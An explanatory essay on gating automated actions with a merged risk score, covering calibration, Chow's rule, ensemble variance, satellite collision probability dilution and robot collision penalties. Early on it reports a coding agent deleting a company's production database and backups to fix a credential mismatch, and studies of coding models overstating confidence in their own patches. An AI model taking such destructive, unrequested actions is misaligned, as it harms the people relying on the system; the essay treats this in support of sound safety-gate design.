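# Combining failure probability, confidence and predictive variance into one risk score for gating actions

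## What the three signals measure

Automated systems increasingly take actions, such as grasping a part, clearing a medical scan that no doctor will then review, or changing a company's database. A designer can add a gate, which is a rule that determines whether a proposed action is executed, held (not carried out) or escalated to a person or a stronger checker. The gate often has three signals available: the predicted probability that the action will fail, the model's confidence in its choice, and the variance of its predictions. Many designers combine these into one merged score, which the gate compares with a threshold. Whether they should depends on what each signal measures, and the three overlap more than their names suggest.

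### The failure event

Suppose an agent at a car-rental firm is about to change the return date in a customer's booking record. Most such changes are harmless, but an agent with write access can do serious damage quickly. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, with a single call to the company's cloud provider. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* relays the founder Jer Crane's account that the agent had run into a credential mismatch during routine work in a staging environment (a copy of the system used for testing) and deleted a storage volume to fix it. The volume held live data and the latest backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the provider's interface required no confirmation. According to Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026), the provider restored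 all the data two days later from internal emergency backups and now requires confirmation before any deletion.

A failure probability has no meaning until someone precisely defines the failure event, the bad outcome whose probability the gate estimates. The deletion was not a failed call, because the command ran without error, and it was not a "permanent loss of data", because the data came back. It counts as a failure only under a definition such as "customers cannot reach their bookings" or "the agent destroys something that nobody asked it to touch". For the booking record, the failure event could be that the record holds a return date the customer did not ask for after the change.

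With agents, the usual mistake is to confuse the probability that a step is correct with the probability that the whole task succeeds. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) wants a confidence score that lets a controller continue, verify or escalate at each step. He argues that the score should refer to the eventual success of the whole episode, because long tasks have many valid routes and "this step is correct" is therefore poorly defined. The argument is less compelling for a gate on a single write, since a wrong return date is wrong however the rest of the conversation goes. An agent could properly assign 0.98 to "this write is correct" and 0.70 to "the customer's request ends well" at the same moment, so a gate that confuses the two will be off by a wide margin.

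### Failure probability and confidence

The direct way to estimate a failure probability is to train a predictor on past cases. A developer collects logged actions, labels each 1 if the failure event followed and 0 if not, and describes each by features known before it ran, such as the kind of command, the table it touches and the wording of the request. The developer then fits a model that turns these features into a number between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, a common small model, computes a weighted sum s of the features and returns 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

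*ToolGate* (2026) describes a gate with this construction for agents that answer questions about images. A logistic regression much smaller than the agent scores each proposed tool call from a numerical encoding of the text and some structural features of the call, and the call runs only if the score reaches a threshold. The score estimates usefulness, not failure probability. A call is labeled positive if it turned a wrong provisional answer into a right one in an episode that ended in success. This label only approximates whether the final answer would be better with the call than without it, because a log records only one of those two outcomes. Failure predictors have a related problem, because actions that an earlier gate held have no recorded outcome.

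Confidence is the model's own estimate of how likely its choice is to be right. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it picks. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word). A developer can average these probabilities, multiply them, or compute their entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the alternatives. The developer can also prompt the model to include a confidence number in its response.

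Token probabilities describe text, so they are an awkward guide to actions. Two database commands can be written differently but have the same effect on a record, which splits the probability between them and makes each look doubtful. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate the problem with "Paris" and "It's Paris", and note that whether two actions are the same also depends on their consequences. A command that nobody should run can also consist entirely of tokens with probabilities near 1, and this opposite error is worse for a gate.

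Stated confidence at least refers to the right event if the prompt names the failure, but without further training it can be far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding models estimate the chance that a finished patch solved its task. Each model judged patches generated by that same model on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial repairs to real code. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73 percent, but only 35 percent of the patches succeeded. The figures were 77 and 22 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Stronger models have appeared since, and 100 tasks is a small sample, but gaps of 34 to 55 percentage points are too large to be sampling noise.

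The numbers barely ranked successes above failures, so subtracting a constant excess would not fix them. The usual measure of this ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. Kaddour and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 for the three models.

Training a model on episode outcomes makes its stated confidence more predictive. Hathidara took recorded episodes of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three simulated environments (household chores, text games and web shopping), labeled every step with the outcome of its episode, and rewarded the model for stating a confidence close to that outcome. AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.681 for the chores, from 0.578 to 0.722 for the text games and from 0.462 to 0.850 for the shopping. Token entropy had been the better predictor in all three environments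 before training, but afterwards it fell below chance in the text games and the shopping task. A predictor using only the step number and output length reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, so some of the gain is less impressive than it looks. With those two factors removed, the trained confidence still scored 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, against roughly chance for the untrained model, so it does carry a real signal. Confidence trained this way is effectively a failure predictor, since it uses the same labels and the same target with the sign reversed.

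### How to tell whether the numbers are any good

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For example, about 10 percent of the actions with a stated failure probability of 10 percent should fail. If Y is 1 when an action fails and 0 otherwise, and q is the stated probability of failure, then calibration requires Pr(Y = 1 | q) = q for every value that q takes.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the actions into bins by their stated probability, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the absolute gap in each bin between the failure rate and the average q. The ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the share of actions in each bin:

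ECE = Σ (share of actions in bin) × |failure rate in bin − average q in bin|

Kaddour and colleagues report an ECE of 0.42 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.37 for Claude Opus 4.5 on the patch-review task. Prompting the models to look for bugs before giving a number lowered these to 0.30 and 0.24. Lin and colleagues point out that ECE varies with the number of bins and the placement of their edges, enough to change which of two methods has the lower ECE.

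A larger limitation is that a perfectly calibrated score can be useless. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed database changes would fail. A score of 0.10 for every change has an ECE of zero, but it can't be used to choose which changes to stop. A second score assigns 0.02 to 800 of the changes, of which 16 fail, and 0.42 to the other 200, of which 84 fail. Its ECE is also zero, but it is clearly more useful because it separates the riskier changes from the safer ones.

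The Brier score tells them apart. It is the average of (q − Y)², so lower is better, and it comes to 0.09 for the constant score and 0.0644 for the second. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 shows where the difference comes from:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + base-rate term

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, which is zero for both scores here. The base-rate term is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both. Resolution measures how far the groups' failure rates lie from the overall rate. It is 0 for the constant score and 0.0256 for the other.

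The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to misstate a probability. If an action fails with probability θ, the expected score for stating q is θ(1 − θ) + (q − θ)², which is lowest at q = θ. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and Hathidara uses the Brier score as the training reward for that reason. The θ(1 − θ) term is the loss that remains even for a forecaster who knows θ.

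Coverage is the share of proposed actions that the gate lets through. Selective risk is the average loss among those actions, which equals their failure rate if each failure counts as a loss of 1. With a threshold of 0.05, the second score above yields a coverage of 80 percent and a selective risk of 2 percent. The constant score can only let everything through, at a risk of 10 percent, or let nothing through. Neither measure includes the loss from holding an action. Lin and colleagues name this as a weakness for agents, which may have to stop halfway through a job that they cannot undo.

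### Variance and its two parts

Predictive variance can mean either the total spread of the outcome or the disagreement between models, and these two quantities behave quite differently. Both usually come from an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task, for instance from different random starting points.

Suppose an ensemble has M members, member m gives the action a failure probability pₘ, and p is the mean of the pₘ. If we pick a member at random and the action fails with that member's probability, the overall chance of failure is p. Let Y be 1 if the action fails and 0 otherwise. Then Y² equals Y, so the variance of Y, called the total variance, is p − p², or p(1 − p).

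To split it, take first the variance that each member expects on its own, pₘ(1 − pₘ), and average over the members. The result is p minus the mean of the pₘ². Next take the variance of the pₘ around p, which is the mean of the pₘ² minus p². In the sum of the two, the mean of the pₘ² cancels and p − p² is left:

p(1 − p) = mean of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of the pₘ

The identity is exact if the variance on the right is calculated by dividing by M. Many statistics packages divide by M − 1 by default, and then the two sides do not match.

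The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty due to chance in the outcome, which would remain even if the true odds were known. The second is the epistemic part, which comes from not knowing those odds. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) derives the same split from the law of total variance for any distribution over the true odds, and extends it to several classes by treating each class as its own yes/no question and adding up the results. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) uses the split in that form. Total variance is also the lowest expected squared error without knowing the true odds, and the epistemic part is how much that error would fall, on average, if they were known.

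Two hypothetical changes to the booking record show how much the parts can differ. Action A writes to a record that another program also updates, and about one write in ten collides with an update and ends up wrong. All ten members of the ensemble predict a failure probability of 0.10. Action B writes the date into a field whose format is not documented. The write will always be right if the format puts the day first and always wrong if it puts the month first. Nine members predict a failure probability of 0 and one predicts 1.

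| | Members' estimates | Mean p | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | ten say 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Action B | nine say 0, one says 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

If the agent performed action A a hundred times, about ten of the writes would fail. If it performed action B a hundred times, either all hundred would succeed or all hundred would fail, and the ensemble's estimate of the chance that they all fail is one in ten. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases. Reading the field's documentation, if it exists, would show whether action B works, but studying the collision rate for another month would not make action A any less likely to fail.

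Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, argue that the distinction between aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) holds only within a given model of the situation. A coin toss is chance to most people, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could largely predict it. On their account, what counts as epistemic depends on which checks are available. If the gate could query whether the other program is busy with the record, most of the aleatoric uncertainty in action A would become epistemic, and one query would remove it.

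Variance is one of several ways to measure uncertainty and split it into aleatoric and epistemic parts. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) derive total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from any proper score. The logarithmic score gives the entropy version, in which both actions have a total of about 0.47 bits. With the zero-one loss, which counts wrong verdicts, both totals are 0.10, which is one minus the probability of the more likely outcome. Under each of these measures, A's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric and B's is entirely epistemic, so the example does not depend on which one is used.

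Suppose half the members predict a failure probability of 0.05 and half predict 0.45. The variance of the pₘ is 0.04, but the zero-one version puts the epistemic part at zero because every member predicts "no failure" as the likelier outcome. That is sensible if the gate's threshold is 50 percent. If the threshold is 10 percent, half the estimates fall below it and half above, so the disagreement is the most important fact about the action.

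All this assumes an ensemble, but most deployed language models are a single set of weights. Sale and colleagues observe that a single probabilistic classifier cannot represent epistemic uncertainty, because it gives one estimate with no spread around it. Lin and colleagues conclude that treating a single language model as the whole ensemble sets epistemic uncertainty to zero, so uncertainty due to missing knowledge is attributed to chance.

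Repeated sampling is the common substitute, and it can produce the reverse error. Suppose a developer asks one model ten times whether the change will fail and records only yes or no. Each answer enters the formula as 0 or 1, so every pₘ(1 − pₘ) is zero and the formula counts all the variance as epistemic. A model that consistently assigns a 0.10 probability of failure will typically return about nine noes and one yes, which makes action A look exactly like action B. Sampling stated probabilities instead avoids this artifact, but the spread then reflects how the model's wording varies from run to run, which may not track gaps in its knowledge.

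### What overlaps, and what low variance leaves out

If confidence is well calibrated for the same event as the failure probability, then among actions with confidence c, a fraction c succeed and 1 − c fail. One minus confidence is therefore another estimate of the failure probability, and a formula that adds the two counts the same quantity twice. A second estimate can still be useful. The two scores for the 1,000 database changes were both perfectly calibrated but disagreed about nearly every action, because one used information that the other lacked. A designer with two such estimates would naturally use both to work out the best single estimate. If confidence refers to a different event, such as the correctness of one step when the failure probability concerns the whole task, then it is a separate quantity, and one minus confidence is not the failure probability.

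Total variance overlaps with the failure probability even more completely, since p(1 − p) depends only on p. It rises from 0 at p = 0 to 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at p = 1, so it ranks actions in the same order as p below 0.5 and in reverse order above it. Suppose all ten members give a deletion a failure probability of 0.99. Its total variance is 0.0099, about a ninth of the figure for action A, and its epistemic part is zero. A gate that allowed only low-variance actions would allow the deletion and stop the routine booking change. Confidence has the same problem if it comes from the failure predictor, which in this case is 99 percent confident that the deletion will fail.

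Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, three coding models estimated the odds of success before work on each task began. On 87 percent of the tasks, all three estimates fell on the same side of 50 percent, but only 13 percent of those unanimous verdicts were correct. Under the bug-hunting prompt, the models agreed on 44 percent of tasks, and still only 38 percent of those verdicts were correct. Models with similar training make similar mistakes, and the variance of the pₘ reflects only the mistakes they don't share.

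The split of the variance is therefore the only information in the table that the failure probability does not already contain. Actions A and B have the same mean and total variance, but the uncertainty is about the outcome for A and about the odds for B, where the ensemble members disagree. The gate could use the mean alone and treat the two actions alike, or it could raise B's score because of the disagreement. It could also combine all the signals in a weighted or trained formula, with the weights fitted to past outcomes. Or it could keep the signals separate, deciding A from its failure probability and sending B to someone who can look up the date format.

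## The view that one calibrated failure probability is enough

Defenders of a gate that uses only the mean failure probability think it should treat the two booking changes alike. They argue that once a designer has assigned a loss to each kind of mistake, the failure probability alone determines whether executing or holding has the lower expected loss.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a failed change costs the rental firm 10, a held change costs 2 in delay and staff time, and a successful change costs nothing. Executing an action with failure probability p then costs 10p on average, and holding it costs 2. Holding is cheaper when 10p > 2, so the gate should hold the action when p > 0.2. Executing action A or action B costs 1 on average, half the cost of holding it, so both go ahead. With a loss of L for a failure and H for a hold, the rule is:

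hold if p > H / L

Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and used them to work out the best recognition system. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* attributes the cost-based model of rejection to his 1970 paper. In the usual version for classifiers, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, and the classifier answers only if the probability of its most likely class exceeds 1 − c. Dividing the booking losses by 10 gives c = 0.2, so the classifier answers only if that probability exceeds 80 percent.

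The rule assumes that holding an action causes the same loss whether or not the action would have failed. If holding a bad action causes no loss and holding a good one causes a loss of 2, the gate should compare 10p with 2(1 − p), and the threshold falls to one in six. The failure probability is still the only information about the action that the gate needs.

The gate doesn't need a very precise failure probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point with c = 0.2: once the probability of a class is above 0.8, whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96 makes no difference. A gate that assigns 0.02 to actions that fail 8 percent of the time is badly calibrated but still makes the right decision on all of them. Errors do more harm when they put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. If the gate assigns 0.15 to actions that fail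 30 percent of the time, it executes them at an average cost of 3 when holding would have cost 2.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A defender of the single probability would instead correct the estimate by replacing each stated value with the failure rate observed among past actions that received it. No other rule that uses only this corrected number has a lower expected loss than Chow's. A rule that also uses other information might, so defenders want the estimate to include that information.

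### Where severity comes in

Failures differ in how much they cost. The National Academies, in an appendix on probabilistic risk analysis, describe risk as a combination of probability and utility, which one computes by multiplying the two for each outcome and adding up the products. For a gate, this means:

expected loss of executing = Σ (probability of outcome) × (loss from outcome)

Suppose a wrong return date carries a loss of 10 and a destroyed bookings table a loss of 10,000. A cleanup script with a 0.001 chance of destroying the table has an expected loss of 10, so the gate should hold it, although its failure probability is a hundredth of action A's. The designer could get the same result by leaving the probability unchanged and lowering the threshold for this script to 2/10,000, or 0.0002. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) similarly states Chow's rule with a rejection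 cost c(x) that can differ from case to case.

Multiplying failure probability by severity produces a merged score, but severity describes the consequences of failure and adds no second measure of uncertainty. Severity has to multiply the probability because a gate that added the two would hold a command with no chance of causing damage if the potential damage were severe enough.

### The double-counting argument

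Many designers will still feel that action B deserves more caution than action A, because the ensemble members disagree about it. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, addressed this intuition, with the failure of nuclear power plants as his example. He treats uncertainty about a probability as uncertainty about a "definitive number", the number one would adopt as the probability if one knew it. Call this number θ. If θ were known, executing the action would cost 10θ on average. Since it is unknown, the expected cost is the average of 10θ over its possible values, and a constant factor can move outside an average:

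E[10θ] = 10 × E[θ] = 10p

For action B, θ is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, so the expected cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. For action A, θ is 0.10 and the expected cost is also 1. The spread of θ does not affect the expected cost. The one ensemble member that predicts certain failure already raises B's mean θ from 0 to 0.10, so a gate that also adds a term for disagreement counts that prediction twice.

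Suppose the gate uses p plus twice the variance of the members' estimates, with the threshold still at 0.2. Action A keeps its score of 0.10, but B's rises to 0.28 and the gate holds it. Executing 1,000 unrelated actions like B, each with its own undocumented field, would produce about 100 failures and a total loss of about 1,000. Holding them all would lose 2,000. The variance penalty can only change decisions by turning executions into holds, and it only does so when p is at or below 0.2, where executing was no worse than holding. Raising the threshold to compensate would let the gate execute actions it should hold. With a threshold of 0.3, it would execute an action for which every member's estimate is 0.25, at an expected loss of 2.5 compared with 2 for holding.

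Adding the total variance instead is less harmful but pointless. With the threshold at 0.2, the score p + p(1 − p) only lowers the limit on p from 0.2 to about 0.106. Raising the threshold to 0.36 restores the original gate exactly.

Howard also rejects the median, which some had suggested using instead of the mean. The median of the ten estimates for action B is 0, so a gate that used it would treat a one-in-ten chance of certain failure as no risk.

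Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, give the corresponding result for classifiers. If all inputs come from the population the classifier was built for, the optimal gate only compares the expected loss on each input with the loss from rejecting it. The same ranking is optimal for a designer who cannot weigh mistakes against rejections and instead fixes the coverage, because it minimizes selective risk at that coverage. If some inputs come from a different population, the optimal score gains a second term, which grows with how typical the input is of that other population. This term also follows from minimizing expected loss, so it is consistent with the principle, but a failure predictor trained only on familiar cases will not include it.

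The argument applies to a single decision. Howard shows that the probability of several failures in repeated trials depends on more than the mean of θ. The probability that both writes fail is 0.01 if the agent performs action A twice and 0.10 if it performs action B twice. After one failure, the probability that the next write also fails is the mean of θ² divided by the mean of θ, which is still 0.10 for A but 1 for B. In Howard's nuclear example, the failure of one plant can significantly raise the probability we should assign to another plant failing.

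If losses add up and the gate decides on all the runs in advance, the expected loss is still 10p per run and the spread still doesn't affect the decision. The spread does matter if failures compound, for example when staff can correct one wrong booking by hand but not a hundred, or if the gate can use the first result when deciding on the second run. The argument also assumes that the goal is to minimize average loss. A designer might instead want to limit regret, which is the loss beyond that of the best choice under the true odds.

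### Experiments with total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, test which measure of uncertainty a classifier should use to decide when to abstain. They first prove that the classifier should accept predictions in order of expected loss, starting with the lowest, because this gives the lowest average loss whatever fraction it accepts. Total uncertainty is the expected loss according to the model's own beliefs, so it should be the criterion.

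The researchers trained random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, with 20 trees each. The task in the CoverType dataset is to predict the type of forest on a plot of land from map data, and the task in Poker Hand is to predict the type of a poker hand. The researchers ranked 10,000 test cases by uncertainty, rejected the most uncertain ones first and recorded the error rate among the rest at every level of rejection. The area under the resulting curve is the average of those error rates, so lower is better. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs, with both the errors and the uncertainty measured by the zero-one loss.

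| Criterion for rejecting | CoverType | Poker Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.204 ± 0.004 | 0.156 ± 0.015 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.225 ± 0.007 | 0.236 ± 0.009 |
| Epistemic part | 0.233 ± 0.001 | 0.193 ± 0.022 |

With the zero-one loss, total uncertainty is the estimated probability that the prediction is wrong, so the criterion that performed best is the failure probability. Its advantage over the epistemic part on Poker Hand is uncertain, because there were only three runs and their results varied. But Hofman and colleagues repeated the comparison with the logarithmic and Brier scores, for both the task and the uncertainty measure, and total uncertainty had a lower area than either of its parts in all 18 combinations of dataset, task and measure.

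The aleatoric part came second in every CoverType comparison, and the epistemic part came second in every Poker Hand comparison. Tree depth probably explains some of this difference, since the CoverType trees were limited to 5 levels and the Poker Hand trees to 20. Deep trees tend to make near-certain predictions, so most of the uncertainty appears as disagreement between them.

The choice of measure mattered about as much as which part of the uncertainty was measured. On CoverType, total uncertainty measured by entropy scored 0.234 for zero-one errors, no better than the epistemic part in the table. Entropy works poorly here because it also depends on how the probability is spread over the classes the classifier did not choose. A prediction of 0.50 for each of two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. A prediction of 0.55 for one class and 0.15 for each of three others has about 1.7 bits, so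 an entropy gate would reject it first, although it is more likely to be right. This problem doesn't arise when failure and success are the only outcomes, because both measures then rank actions identically.

The experiments compared total uncertainty with each of its parts, but not with a score that adds an extra epistemic term to the total. The case against such a score therefore still depends on the theory, which assumes that the ensemble's beliefs are reasonable. Hofman and colleagues warn that poor beliefs will make the ranking less reliable. The test cases also came from the same data as the training cases, where an ensemble's average is most trustworthy. The researchers recommend epistemic uncertainty for recognizing unfamiliar inputs, but their experiments on that task compare only different versions of it.

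### Probability dilution

The most serious objection to relying on the probability alone comes from satellite collision warnings. When a satellite is about to pass close to another object, its operator can stay on course or maneuver. Staying on course is the action, a collision is the failure, and a maneuver corresponds to a hold.

Suppose the tracking data predict a direct hit, so the predicted miss distance is zero, and the two objects have a combined radius R of 10 meters. The relative position has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s in each of the two directions perpendicular to the relative motion. The probability density of a true miss distance r is then (r/s²) × exp(−r²/(2s²)), and integrating it from 0 to R gives the collision probability:

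p = 1 − exp(−R²/(2s²))

| Position error s | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 1 m | almost 1 |
| 10 m | 0.39 |
| 100 m | 0.005 |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 |

Worse tracking makes staying on course look safer, even though the best estimate in every row is a direct hit. Aerospace researchers call this probability dilution. If the predicted miss distance is 50 meters instead, the collision probability peaks at about 0.015 when s is about 35 meters and is lower when s is smaller or larger. Hejduk and Snow observe in *CA Risk Assessment for “Dilution Region” Events* that a collision risk can count as low either because the operator knows the objects will miss each other or because the operator knows so little that any particular outcome, including a collision, is improbable.

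Adding the ensemble's disagreement to the score would not solve this. Suppose each ensemble member predicts one possible pair of positions, so its failure probability is 0 or 1. The variance of those probabilities is p(1 − p), which at s = 1,000 meters is also about 0.00005, because nearly every member predicts a miss. The predicted positions vary widely, which reflects the ignorance about them, but the failure probabilities barely vary.

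Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, calculated how this affects a fixed threshold. A group at NASA treats collision probabilities above 0.00044 as high risk. If a head-on collision is coming, the chance of missing it is roughly the threshold divided by the highest probability that the tracking quality allows. The warning therefore catches 91.2 percent of such collisions when the position error s is 10 times the combined radius, and 64.8 percent when it is 20 times. Beyond 33.74 times it catches none, because no data could push the probability above the threshold. For the 10-meter pair, that limit is about 337 meters. Errors of hundreds of meters are usual, and they can grow to kilometers for predictions made more than a week ahead.

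Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a general result they call the false confidence theorem. It covers any method that turns data into an ordinary probability density over an unknown quantity. For any such method, there is some false statement about the quantity to which the method will assign at least 99 percent probability in at least 99 percent of the data sets it might receive. The theorem also holds for other high levels of probability and frequency.

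The proof uses a ceiling that the density stays below in 99 percent of data sets, and a region around the true value small enough that its size times the ceiling is 0.01. In those data sets, the region has a probability of at most 0.01, so the false statement "the value lies outside this region" gets a probability of at least 0.99. More data makes the region smaller, but such a region always exists.

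For many problems the region is too small to be important, and Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether the affected statement matters. For satellites, however, the small region is the set of positions in which the two objects collide.

They argue that the calculation goes wrong by treating ignorance as chance. Firing a badly controlled thruster in a random direction would make the satellite's path more variable and a collision less likely, but recomputing the path from worse data doesn't change where the satellite goes. Since probabilities must add up to 1, lowering the probability of a collision raises the probability of no collision, even when the data support neither outcome.

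Balch and colleagues would instead draw a region around each predicted position, sized to contain the true position at a known rate, and maneuver whenever the two regions overlap. With regions extending four standard deviations, this caps the collision rate at 0.227 percent if the tracking errors are normally distributed and unbiased. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, a comment first published in 2020, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2026) agree that Bayesian analyses can mislead here but dispute how widely the theorem applies. They argue that confidence distributions, which statisticians construct from the long-run accuracy of a method, avoid false confidence.

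### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept every number in the table and see nothing wrong. At s = 1,000 meters, the operator knows only that the objects will pass within a few kilometers of each other, and almost all such passes are misses. If the error estimate is right and no position was more likely than another beforehand, about one in 20,000 of these approaches ends in a collision. The probability is then calibrated, even though an operator using the NASA threshold would miss every collision in this group. Balch and colleagues calculate detection rates for cases where a collision is coming, but the operator has to decide without knowing whether one is.

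To the Bayesian, the overlap rule seems to require too many maneuvers. With a position error of a kilometer for each satellite, the regions overlap whenever the predicted miss distance is under about 8 kilometers, so the operator would maneuver constantly. On the Bayesian's assumptions, the collision rate in the last row of the table is 0.005 percent with no maneuvers at all, far below the cap of 0.227 percent. Unlike the Bayesian figure, the cap would hold even if every approach were a true collision course. The choice between the two depends largely on how much one trusts the assumptions about which approaches are typical.

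Satellite practitioners have mostly kept using collision probability. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, by Hejduk, Snow and Newman, concedes that this probability can give a false sense of safety, but concludes that operators deciding whether to maneuver should treat a value from the dilution region like any other. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, complain that many proposed alternatives cover the theory but don't answer the practical questions of adoption.

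Under Chow's rule, the operator expresses caution through the losses. If the loss from a collision is 10,000 times the loss from a maneuver, the threshold is 0.0001 and the operator should stay on course at a collision probability of 0.00005. If it is a million times as large, which is conceivable given the danger that debris poses to other satellites, the threshold is 0.000001 and the operator should maneuver at the same probability.

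On the Bayesian account, the poor tracking has changed the value of better data. With the ratio of 10,000 again, the operator will maneuver anyway at s = 1 meter, so perfect tracking is worth almost nothing. At s = 100 meters, it is worth almost a whole maneuver. At s = 1,000 meters, the operator stays on course with an expected loss of half a maneuver, and perfect tracking would remove nearly all of that loss, so the value rises and then falls as the error grows. Howard's argument for the mean applied only to decisions made without further information, and Balch and colleagues also advise gathering more data when the approach is still days away.

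Even if one accepts this reply, a low probability can't be read as evidence that an action is safe, and it doesn't show how far the next measurement might move it. If the gate has a third option, such as running a check before acting, the decision requires more information than p. The reply also depends on the error estimate. At s = 1,000 meters, an operator who doubles the assumed error cuts the collision probability to a quarter, and the mistake can't be detected from the resulting number.

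How much of this applies to other gates depends on what counts as failure. Balch and colleagues point out that dilution occurs because the set of positions that count as a collision is bounded. A robot arm that must avoid a small obstacle has the same problem. For a robot that must place its gripper within 10 millimeters of a target, the small region is success, so the failure probability from the same formula rises from 0.61 at a position error of 10 millimeters to 0.995 at 100 millimeters. The date field in action B has only two possible formats, and an ensemble with no information about which one applies would give a failure probability of 0.5, so the gate would hold the change.

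## The view that doubt about the model should raise the score

A designer who wants the gate to treat action B more cautiously than action A can add a penalty for disagreement to the mean failure probability:

score = p + k × (standard deviation of the members' estimates)

The score is p, the mean of the ensemble's failure estimates, plus k times their standard deviation. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is on the same scale as p, and k sets how heavily disagreement counts. All ten members give action A a failure probability of 0.10, so its standard deviation is 0 and its score is 0.10. Action B has the same mean, but its estimates have a variance of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so with k = 1 its score is 0.40. With a threshold of 0.2, the gate executes A and holds B. Any k above one third gives the same result, and with k = 0 the gate uses the failure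 probability alone.

If Howard is right, this penalty can only make single decisions worse on average, so its defenders need a reason to add it. Two theorems provide one, but neither shows that the penalty should be the standard deviation. Roboticists used the penalty before either theorem appeared.

### The penalty in robot control

A robot learning to avoid obstacles has to hit some first, and collisions are harmless only at low speed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) used the disagreement between neural networks to decide how fast the robot should move while it learned. They trained each network on a different resampled copy of the robot's experience to predict collisions from a camera image and a planned sequence of movements. The planner chose the movements with the lowest total cost. To calculate the collision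 part of that cost, they raised the predicted collision probability when the networks disagreed, then multiplied it by the square of the speed, so disagreement slowed the robot down instead of stopping it.

Kahn and colleagues add the penalty before they convert the networks' outputs into a probability. Each network produces a raw number f, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns raw numbers into probabilities. Their score is:

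score = logistic(mean of f + k × standard deviation of f)

They compute the spread from the raw outputs because the logistic function flattens large negative numbers. Raw outputs of −5 and −10 are far apart, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.0067 and 0.00005, so a spread computed from the probabilities would barely show the disagreement.

In simulation, a small quadrotor had to fly forward at 0.5 meters per second past a cylindrical obstacle. Without the penalty, it came close to that speed by the end of training but had high-speed collisions along the way. The penalty made its collisions slower, although a large k also reduced its final performance. To test whether any added caution would work as well, Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made flying worse without making training safer, and a constant of 100 made training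 much safer but hurt performance badly. The disagreement therefore carried information about where the robot should slow down.

The results on real vehicles are similar, but there is less evidence for them. A quadrotor with k = 2 had substantially fewer collisions over five runs and took longer to approach its target speed. A model car with k = 1 had 13 percent fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 meters per second, with similar task performance, but that figure comes from only two runs per setting.

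A defender of the single probability would raise the loss assigned to a collision instead. Kahn and colleagues tried this in simulation and found that it did not make training safer. This is weaker evidence against the single probability than it seems, because their version without a penalty averages the networks' raw outputs and then converts the average to a probability, rather than averaging the probabilities themselves. If nine networks output −6 and one outputs 6, the average is −4.8, which converts to a collision probability of 0.008. The mean of the ten probabilities is 0.10. The standard deviation of the raw outputs is 3.6, so with k = 1 the penalized score is 0.23. Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from correcting an underestimate that averaging the probabilities would have avoided.

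The robot was also learning from each flight, so a slow collision improved its later predictions. Howard's argument does not cover later learning, so it does not rule out caution for the sake of learning.

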